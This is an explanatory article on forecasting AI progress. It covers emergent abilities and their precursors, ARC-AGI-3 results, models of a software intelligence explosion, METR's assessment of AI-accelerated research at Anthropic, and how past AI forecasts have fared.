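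They add that language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so an ability that seems to come from a model's size may come from the data instead. To show emergence in the stricter sense, researchers would have to find a new, simpler structure inside the model that produces the ability.

A forecaster doesn't need the word. The demand to look inside the model matters more, because the choice of scoring rule can produce a jump in scores but can't change how the model works.

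Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, whose developers had saved copies throughout training. Each size had ten training runs that differed in the random seed, which sets the initial values of a model's parameters. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. All the runs at the two largest sizes learned to do it, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied a lot between runs of the same size.

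In a single training run of 143,000 steps, the probability the model gave the correct number stayed very low, then shot up between two saved copies made 1,000 steps apart. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump.

The jump seems to come from changes in the model's attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token counts in predicting the next one. At the jump, several heads went from spreading their weight almost evenly to concentrating it on the relevant tokens. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump into the model from just before it, the earlier model gained most of the ability.

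These models are tiny, and the researchers tested most abilities on a single example. But if large models behave similarly, when an ability appears depends partly on luck. Suppose half of all training runs at a certain size would produce some ability. An observer who sees only one of those models can't tell whether its size or its random seed made the difference. Companies rarely repeat their largest runs, so this uncertainty would be hard to remove.

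The same experiments suggest how smooth averages can arise from abrupt changes. In an artificial task, a model had to learn 16 separate rules, one for each digit of its output. It learned individual rules suddenly, in an order that depended on the random seed, and its total error fell in visible steps. A language model learns far more than 16 things, and if it learns most of them in small jumps at different times, the jumps could add up to a nearly smooth curve. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a similar hypothesis from other researchers and consider it worth studying, but nobody has established that it explains scaling laws.

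### Forecasting a jump from its precursor

Even if an ability appears at a random time, its arrival can still be predictable if something visible happens first. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested this on induction, the ability to continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. If "Harry" was followed by "Potter" once, a model with this ability predicts "Potter" after the next "Harry".

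The mechanism is unusually well understood. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) explains that it needs two kinds of attention head working together. A previous-token head links each token to the one before it, and an induction head uses these links to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. In an earlier study of 34 models, which the review describes, every model with more than one layer acquired the ability abruptly, and previous-token heads formed first.

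Howe trained 30 small models with identical settings but different seeds, and they acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. In each run, he used the time when a previous-token head had formed to predict when induction would follow. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, where 1 would mean the runs reached both points in exactly the same order. The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of the training it took to acquire induction. A rule based on the model's prediction error ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, by which time the jump was practically under way.

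The high correlation makes the forecast sound more impressive than it was, since the 30 runs did not differ much. Always guessing 6,525 steps, the middle of the range, would never have been wrong by more than 875. Howe's method still narrowed the range considerably. Its forecast intervals were about 300 steps wide and contained the true time in all 15 runs he had held back for testing. He then fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new runs, where it succeeded in 10 out of 10 with a wider model and 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language.

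Howe also looked for conditions in which the rule would fail. He built a language in which previous-token heads were useful for another purpose, then trained ten models that could not acquire induction. The rule wrongly predicted induction in all ten. Adding a second condition, that the model's behaviour must also have begun to change, removed the false alarms. The fixed delay of 975 steps also failed, because halving the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) more than doubled the delay. A proportional rule, that induction arrives at about 1.19 times the step count at the warning, worked better and held in all five runs at a new learning rate.

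The work is a preprint by a single author, who ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card. The models in the main experiment had only two layers. The work covers one ability, named in advance, with a precursor that other researchers had already found. Howe acknowledges that most worrying abilities have no known precursor, and that AI companies don't have dozens of comparable runs to learn the timing from. On other small networks, he also tried a general warning signal that needed no labelled examples of the ability. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed on new runs.

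### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

Among the largest models, the clearest recent jump came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. Humans can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.5% around the test's release in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the beginning of September. But GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on Epoch AI's combined index, close to the existing trend.

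These results are compatible because the index draws on dozens of benchmarks. In a plain average of 40 tests, a 62-point gain on one test raises the average by only about 1.6 points. Epoch's method is more complicated, but a jump on one test has a limited effect there too. In Ganguli's comparison, the index is like a seasonal average and ARC-AGI-3 is like one day.

Part of the jump comes from the way test scores rise. Scores usually change slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in between, so it helps to look at the odds, the ratio of success to failure. If we treat the ARC-AGI-3 score as a success rate, the odds rose about 86-fold in the four months to July and another 3.9-fold in the following six weeks, or roughly threefold each month in both periods. Three scores from different companies' models can't establish a trend, but they don't show a sudden break between March and September. They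 do show very fast progress on this kind of puzzle, much faster than the index would have suggested.

One reason may be that ARC-AGI-3 consists of tasks that people find easy and AI systems found almost impossible. If most of the puzzles require the same few missing skills, a model that acquires those skills will start to solve many of them at about the same time. An index built from very different tests is less likely to jump in this way, because its tests probably don't all depend on the same skills.

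The software around the model also affects the score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with a version that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model. That 37-point difference is larger than the gain from July to September.

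## Whether AI research by AI speeds itself up

The trends described so far come from years in which people did nearly all of the research on AI. They may be a poor guide to a period in which AI systems do much of it, because each improvement in AI would then also improve the researchers. Bostrom put this idea into an equation in *Superintelligence*:

*rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance*

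Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort a further improvement takes. As long as people supply the effort, it grows only as fast as companies hire and invest. Once the system supplies most of it, the effort grows as the system improves. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Growth is faster than exponential if recalcitrance falls and slower if it rises.

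The question is whether the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the researchers' ability to find them. Bostrom had no way to measure recalcitrance and could only argue about whether it would be high or low. More recent work replaces it with a number that can in principle be estimated from data.

### How one number sets the pace

Let *A* be the level of AI software. If *A* doubles, developers can get the same capability from half the compute. Let *I* be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. The simplest model is

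*A = Iʳ*

where *r*, the returns to research, is the number of times the software level doubles when cumulative effort doubles.

Now suppose that AI systems do all of the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as good, the same chips do twice as much research a month, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to *A*. The length of each doubling follows in four steps:

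1. To double *A*, the AI researchers have to multiply *I* by 2^(1/r).
2. So each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. But they now work twice as fast as they did during the one before.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before, which is 2^((1−r)/r).

If *r* is 1, the extra difficulty and the extra speed cancel out, and every doubling takes the same amount of time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

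| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 29 months | 148 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 38 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 20 months |

Ten doublings of software efficiency, about a thousandfold gain, take more than twelve years if *r* is 0.8 and about three if it is 1.2. Progress keeps speeding up when *r* is above 1, which is what Good meant by an explosion, but keeps slowing down when *r* is below 1, even though machines do all the work.

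The model can't hold forever, because if *r* stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 21 months. Any given set of chips must have some best possible software, and *r* has to fall below 1 as developers approach it. A value above 1 therefore implies that an explosion would start, but doesn't determine how far it would go.

Full automation is another strong assumption. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separately models two ways that progress in AI helps research before full automation: AI does more work per chip, and it takes over tasks that only people could do before. The tasks depend on each other, so doing more work per chip soon stops helping if people still have to do some of them. If tasks that only people can do take up 10% of a project's time, AI can make the project at most ten times faster, however many copies the company runs. The limit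 rises to twenty times if the human share falls to 5%, and to a hundred times if it falls to 1%. Much of the speed-up could therefore come late, when AI takes over the last few tasks.

### What *r* might be

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded from the record of past research that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, so *r* could be above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a median *r* of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 15 months when *r* is 3.6 and about 9,000 years when *r* is 0.4.

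A simple way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, over a period when both were steady. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that efficiency and research effort (including staff and compute for experiments) both tripled each year. This gives an *r* of 1, which is on the dividing line.

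But they also list other estimates of efficiency growth, which give very different values of *r*. If research effort triples each year, efficiency growth of 1.5-fold a year (one estimate for small models) gives an *r* of about 0.4. The same researchers' estimate for the largest models, 2.5-fold, gives 0.8. An estimate of 3.5-fold for the whole process of developing a model gives 1.1, and another of tenfold gives 2.1. So published data do not settle whether fully automated research would speed up or slow down.

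The estimates differ so much partly because nobody observes efficiency directly. Researchers work out how much models should have improved from extra compute alone and attribute the rest to better software. This goes wrong if some methods help only in large models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite strong evidence that some do. They illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability is training compute *T* multiplied by the smaller of *T* and software quality *A*. If *T* stays at 100, better software raises capability until *A* reaches 100, but no further. Past software progress would then have depended heavily on the growth of compute at the time, and AIs doing research with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat it.

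Davidson and Houlden wanted to know how big an explosion would be as well as whether one would start. Besides *r*, their model needs three quantities:

- how much research speeds up when a company first deploys AI that can do all of it
- how far today's software is from the best possible
- how much researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work

They put the chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one at about 60%, according to the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one at about 20%. A "year of progress" here means as much progress as better software and more compute together recently produced in a year, but the explosion would have to achieve it through software alone.

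The Effective Altruism Forum version of the paper quotes a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, about the effect of a millionfold improvement. A company that started with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, might end up with 30 million systems, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human and far more capable than any human expert.

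Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of them agreed that they had been too confident about the limits of software, having relied on guesses from people they interviewed. A wider range of possible limits would make the most dramatic explosions more probable. It would also allow for limits closer than they assumed, though the discussion was mostly about more distant ones.

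### Whether labour can replace compute

An AI researcher who thinks of a better training method still has to test it, and tests use chips. Eth and Davidson examined this bottleneck and a second one, the months it takes to train a new model from scratch, and found possible ways around both. The training time matters more as progress gets faster. When *r* is 2, the tenth doubling takes eight days, so it can't wait for a training run that takes months. Developers would have to improve existing models without starting again, or shorten the runs.

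Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the bottleneck on experiments. They focus on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which describes how easily thinking and compute can replace each other in research. If *σ* is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of compute, for instance because careful researchers choose better experiments and run fewer of them. If it is below 1, research needs both, and a shortage of either will hold it back.

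Suppose that labour and compute have equal weight in research and that compute stays fixed. If *σ* is 2, a hundred times as much labour produces about thirty times as much effective research. If *σ* is 0.5, the same increase in labour almost doubles effective research, and no amount of labour could fully double it. With any *σ* below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware would require new ideas to make further ideas so much easier to find that human researchers could set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so a *σ* below 1 would nearly rule out such an explosion.

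They estimated *σ* from how much compute and research labor AI companies bought. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the more a company responds by using compute in place of researchers, the more easily one must substitute for the other. Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

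The simplest version of the model gave a *σ* of 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. Whitfill and Wu then changed the model to count experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of raw compute, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. This version gave −0.10. A negative *σ* is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a *σ* of zero would mean that research needs people and large experiments in fixed proportions. The results differ because the largest models grew faster than the price of compute fell, so large experiments became more expensive relative to wages even as each unit of compute became cheaper.

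Neither estimate is reliable. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. A different ratio wouldn't matter if it were constant, but if the ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong, because the assumption itself keeps the number of large experiments constant. Treating the two estimates as a range that contains the truth would be misleading, since they rest on different views of what an experiment has to be. It would be more useful to find out how well small experiments predict what happens in large models, and whether AI systems will become better than people at making such predictions.

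### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the present, when people and AI systems do research together. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They trace how an improvement in AI affects research, and how that research in turn affects further improvement in AI.

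Better software makes models more capable, more capable models increase the effective amount of research, and more research produces better software. Based on the relation between compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, doubling software efficiency adds an estimated 4.5 points. With *r* at 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points at least double the research effort. That requires roughly 15% more research for each point, which is the difference between the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

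Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on how much research each point adds, so they made a rough calculation. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham's team thinks the survey figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the gain per point is only about 4%.

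The conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is plausible, but it depends on *r*. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per point, so a true fourfold gain would exceed it. The 9% is also an average over a period that began when AI tools hardly helped. The effect of the latest few points matters more now and is probably larger. Cunningham and colleagues make this point too, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

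Other evidence in their paper suggests that the loop is getting stronger. When Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project, Claude models released in 2025 chose better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share measures spending, though, and it started very low.

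The loop could also speed up at first and then stall. Suppose that two processes each use half of the compute for training a model, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total compute to 55%, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if that process needed no compute, the total gain would be only twofold. Some processes also have a low ceiling. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt and consider these spurts likely because AI is better at some parts of the work than others.

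They also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI could get much better at tasks with a clear score, such as making code run faster, without improving as quickly at tasks that need judgement. The narrow abilities might be enough to keep the loop going, and software progress would then accelerate with little effect on the wider economy. If Naam is right that benchmarks overstate what AI does in real work, estimates of the loop's strength based on benchmark scores are too high.

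In practice compute also grows, although the discussion so far has held it fixed. Companies earn more money from better models and spend it on chips and data, which they use to build better models still. This larger loop could cause acceleration even if the software loop alone is too weak, but it is slower because data centres take time to build. It also depends on politics. Local opposition ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to a count from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

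### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies keep most of the quantities in these models secret. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, was the first by an outside group with extensive access to these quantities. METR's view isn't wholly independent of the economic model, since Cunningham works at METR. The organisation is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access to their AI models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

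METR's researchers worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length on his blog thezvi, they had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

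Including unreleased models raises the figure. METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published with its model Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there had been a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

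METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If we apply the 80% to the index, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Researchers at Anthropic mostly use AI as an assistant, and METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

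The speed-up is better established than its cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had already accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models, in three of four measures. That acceleration began well inside METR's baseline period, so it can't easily explain the further speed-up a year later, but it shows that progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Anthropic said the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from human researchers working without much help from AI. The company's statement, quoted in the blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, gives no details. If Anthropic was right, one of the largest jumps in the year that METR measured came mainly from people.

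METR also had doubts about the index. Its tasks are easy to check, and AI may be improving unusually fast on tasks of that kind. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. The estimate could instead be too low, because automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

These doubts matter because the figure implies a very large change in software. A model's capability depends on compute as well as software. If Anthropic's training compute kept growing about fourfold a year, and its software efficiency had been growing threefold, then software progress would have to become about three times as fast for total progress to become 1.9 times as fast. Efficiency would then be growing nearly thirtyfold a year. That may have happened, but one could also reasonably suspect that part of the rise in scores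 comes from the choice of tasks.

Even if the acceleration is real, it may not sustain itself. Suppose that *r* is 1, that research effort has been tripling every year, and that AI then doubles it once. Software progress immediately becomes twice as fast. A year later it is only 1.2 times as fast as before, because the extra research has already used up the easier improvements. To keep progress at double speed, AI has to keep adding more to research each month. METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time, as one would expect if the loop were strengthening, but one year of data from one company can't show whether the loop will pass the threshold.

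METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. This is some evidence against the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two results, at least in the short run. But METR was not confident in its conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, since Anthropic redacted much of it.

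According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

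Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure than METR. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because the polls asked about individual productivity, not the company's overall speed.

People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on real tasks in their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, as IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") reports. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown no longer applies, but the programmers' error about their own speed is still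 relevant. In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff partly because of this kind of error, and also for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

It isn't clear what a multiple like this means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading of the earlier fourfold claim: Anthropic would have to be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post's author thought it very unlikely that the real effect was so large. Someone who writes code four times as fast, or who now writes programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, might honestly report a fourfold gain without meeting this test.

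Even a true 12-fold gain in labour would speed up research by much less than 12 times. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing a model went on researchers' pay. If labour contributes a third of research effort, and the inputs combine as economists usually assume, 12 times as much labour multiplies total effort by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. So the polls and METR's figure need not contradict each other, though the polls may still be unreliable.

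It would help to know how reliable the staff's answers are, because the gains they report are rising quickly. A few months earlier, staff had reported about half as large a gain with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort had actually doubled between the two models, the loop would have passed Cunningham and colleagues' threshold unless the newer model was more than about 4.5 points better. But a doubling of the gain people report in a chat poll is much less than a doubling of research effort.

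Measured output is harder to exaggerate than a personal impression, but it can also mislead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that AI coding tools must have more than doubled what each researcher achieves, because every standard economic model he tried gave that result. He assumed that a line of code is as valuable now as it was before 2025. This is a large assumption, because AI systems can easily produce long programs that do little. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

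### The September 2026 warning

Chan and colleagues' paper on an intelligence explosion appeared on 28 September 2026, before METR's assessment. More than 20 researchers wrote it in a personal capacity. They include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

They describe the same mechanism as Good's article, with figures that Good did not have. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) summarises these figures. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few per cent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI systems reached the level of human experts, a single company could run a workforce equal to millions of top researchers.

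Whether a workforce of that size would cause an explosion depends on how well it could substitute for extra chips. Suppose a company has the equivalent of a thousand top researchers and AI raises this to a million, while its compute for experiments stays the same. If labour and compute have equal weight and *σ* is 0.5, effective research about doubles, which is no more than the speed-up METR already attributes to Anthropic. If *σ* is 2, it grows by a factor of about 270, enough to do decades of research at the old rate within a few months.

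## How past forecasts of AI have fared

Nobody can yet judge the accuracy of a forecast of an intelligence explosion, but people have been forecasting AI for decades, and enough time has passed to check many of their predictions. How accurate they were depends a good deal on whether they were predicting the route, the date or the pace.

### Who foresaw the route

Vinge's 1993 essay listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Engineers might build a superhuman computer, a large network of computers and users might "wake up", people might connect themselves to computers so closely that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave a similar list 21 years later: artificial intelligence, the emulation of a whole brain in software, biological improvement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations.

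Both lists include AI, so neither is wrong, but "a superhuman computer" covers almost any method, and the more specific entries have contributed little so far. Neither author proposed that a program would get most of its abilities by learning to predict ordinary text. Bostrom came close when he wrote, in discussing the speed of takeoff, that a machine able to understand what it read could quickly absorb the contents of the internet. But he was thinking of a machine that already had roughly human comprehension, whereas language models acquired their comprehension by reading.

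A few people backed the route AI development actually took, years rather than decades ahead. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an early set of scaling laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A few months later, after OpenAI had described GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that training ever larger networks of the same kind could lead to general intelligence. He gave reasoning that others could check and a company could act on, and complained that most researchers didn't take the idea seriously.

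The next major change was the reasoning model, which OpenAI first released in September 2024, though researchers had already described its main parts. In *STaR* (2022), Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning on many problems, trained it on the reasoning that led to right answers, and repeated the process, which is a simple form of reinforcement learning. In July 2023 Noam Brown, who had built programs that play poker and Diplomacy, joined OpenAI and announced that he would look for a general way to improve AI's answers by letting it think longer, as those programs do before a move. He thought an answer could be worth a thousand times the usual cost if it included a new cancer drug. So some specialists knew what they were trying to build a year or two ahead, but they didn't say publicly when it would work or how much it would improve performance, and someone extrapolating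 a trend would have needed to know both.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story published in August 2021, is the best-known attempt to describe the route in detail. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) credits it with several successes, and *Introducing AI 2027*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, adds some failures. Neither assessment is neutral, because Kokotajlo wrote the forecast and Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with him.

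| Claim made in 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Models will do better by writing out intermediate steps | Right |
| Developers will spend $100 million on a training run | Right |
| The US will restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 | It did so in late 2022 |
| AI will beat humans at Diplomacy in 2025 | Meta's program Cicero outscored most human opponents in late 2022 |
| AI-generated propaganda will spread | It had not materialised by 2025 |

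Two of these events came at least a year and a half before Kokotajlo expected them. AI did become able to write propaganda, but people used it for this less than he expected. This is a very good record for a story with so many parts, and it suggests that the route can be at least partly foreseen. But the record covers a period when people did the research, while his later scenario is mostly about a period when AI does it.

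### Dates for human-level AI

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's calculating power and, in 1998, expected cheap machines to match it in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, published a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI, with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

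All four relied heavily on the growth of computing power, and none of their dates has clearly turned out wrong yet. Moravec and Kurzweil were much less accurate about the route. Moravec expected robots to pass through stages comparable to a lizard, a mouse and a monkey before reaching human level, and Kurzweil expected much of the progress to come from scanning the brain and copying its methods. A rough date can still be right when the predicted route is wrong if both routes depend on the same input, and nearly every proposed route depended on cheap compute.

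People still quote some early forecasts that failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century.

Surveys avoid this selection by asking many people at once, but their answers have varied from one survey to the next. A survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 found a median of 2040 for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts then asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in a later round. The 2023 survey also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Their median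 was 2116, almost seventy years later, though this ability should follow almost immediately from the ability to do every task. Most respondents evidently did not base their dates on a worked-out model.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported its expert panel's views in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) in 2047. The panel used a demanding definition, under which AI must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even so, it is striking that the panel and a team of full-time AI forecasters differ by two decades after seeing the same year of progress.

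### How forecasters did on mathematics

Forecasts about mathematics are a better test because the questions were precise and the results are known. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of school competition problems, and the best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and about half by 2025. Google's model Minerva scored 50.3% in a paper published on 30 June 2022.

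That was the last day that counted, so the forecast would have looked far better if it had been due a day earlier. Still, AI systems took less than one year to reach a level the forecasters had expected to take four. The forecasts were also too low for the exam benchmark MMLU, but slightly too high for a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

Other forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

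The same result settled the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky, which grew out of their 2021 exchange. Christiano had put the chance of gold by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky had put it above 16%. Both thought gold unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it about twice the probability, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust his view of the matter about twice as much as Christiano's. If no system had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84 in Christiano's favour, which would have justified only a slight shift towards his view.

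The bet also tested when AI would win gold more than whether progress would come in jumps. The gold medal came early, but DeepMind's systems had already won silver in 2024, one point short of gold. Christiano had given less than a 4% chance that AI would solve the competition's hardest problem, and neither of the systems that won gold in 2025 solved it.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project has published detailed forecasts of takeoff and revised them often enough to show how one team's view of its pace changed. The first, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025 and is a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In it, coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence exists by early 2028.

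In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been its most likely (modal) year and that its medians had been somewhat later. A mode and a median can differ a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, when the total chance reaches 50%.

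The next model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. The trade journalist 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("AGI in 2031, ASI in 2034?"), gives the new model's representative dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence.

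The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported this as a delay to a "doom timeline". It quoted Kokotajlo as saying that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own prediction was now around 2030. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team complained that newspapers had compared its old modal year with its new medians and had mistaken the model's default dates, which came from Eli Lifland's assumptions, for Kokotajlo's view. The complaint was justified, and the dates had moved later by less than the headlines suggested.

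AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) found that measurable progress in the first nine months after the AI 2027 scenario was published had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario allows about 33 months between its publication and superintelligence. At 65% of that pace, superintelligence would take 51 months and arrive in mid-2029. The project later raised the figure to about 75%, which would move the arrival to about December 2028.

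The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that benchmark scores and data centres had pulled this average up, while the extra speed AI had given to research, which matters most to the scenario, had reached only 17% of the predicted value. The AI Futures Project replied that the leading companies' revenue, at first 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it. It also suggested that the 17% was arguably too harsh. Its estimate of AI's help in late 2025 was about the same as the one it had made for early 2025, but the earlier estimate was probably too high, which made real progress during the year look like almost none.

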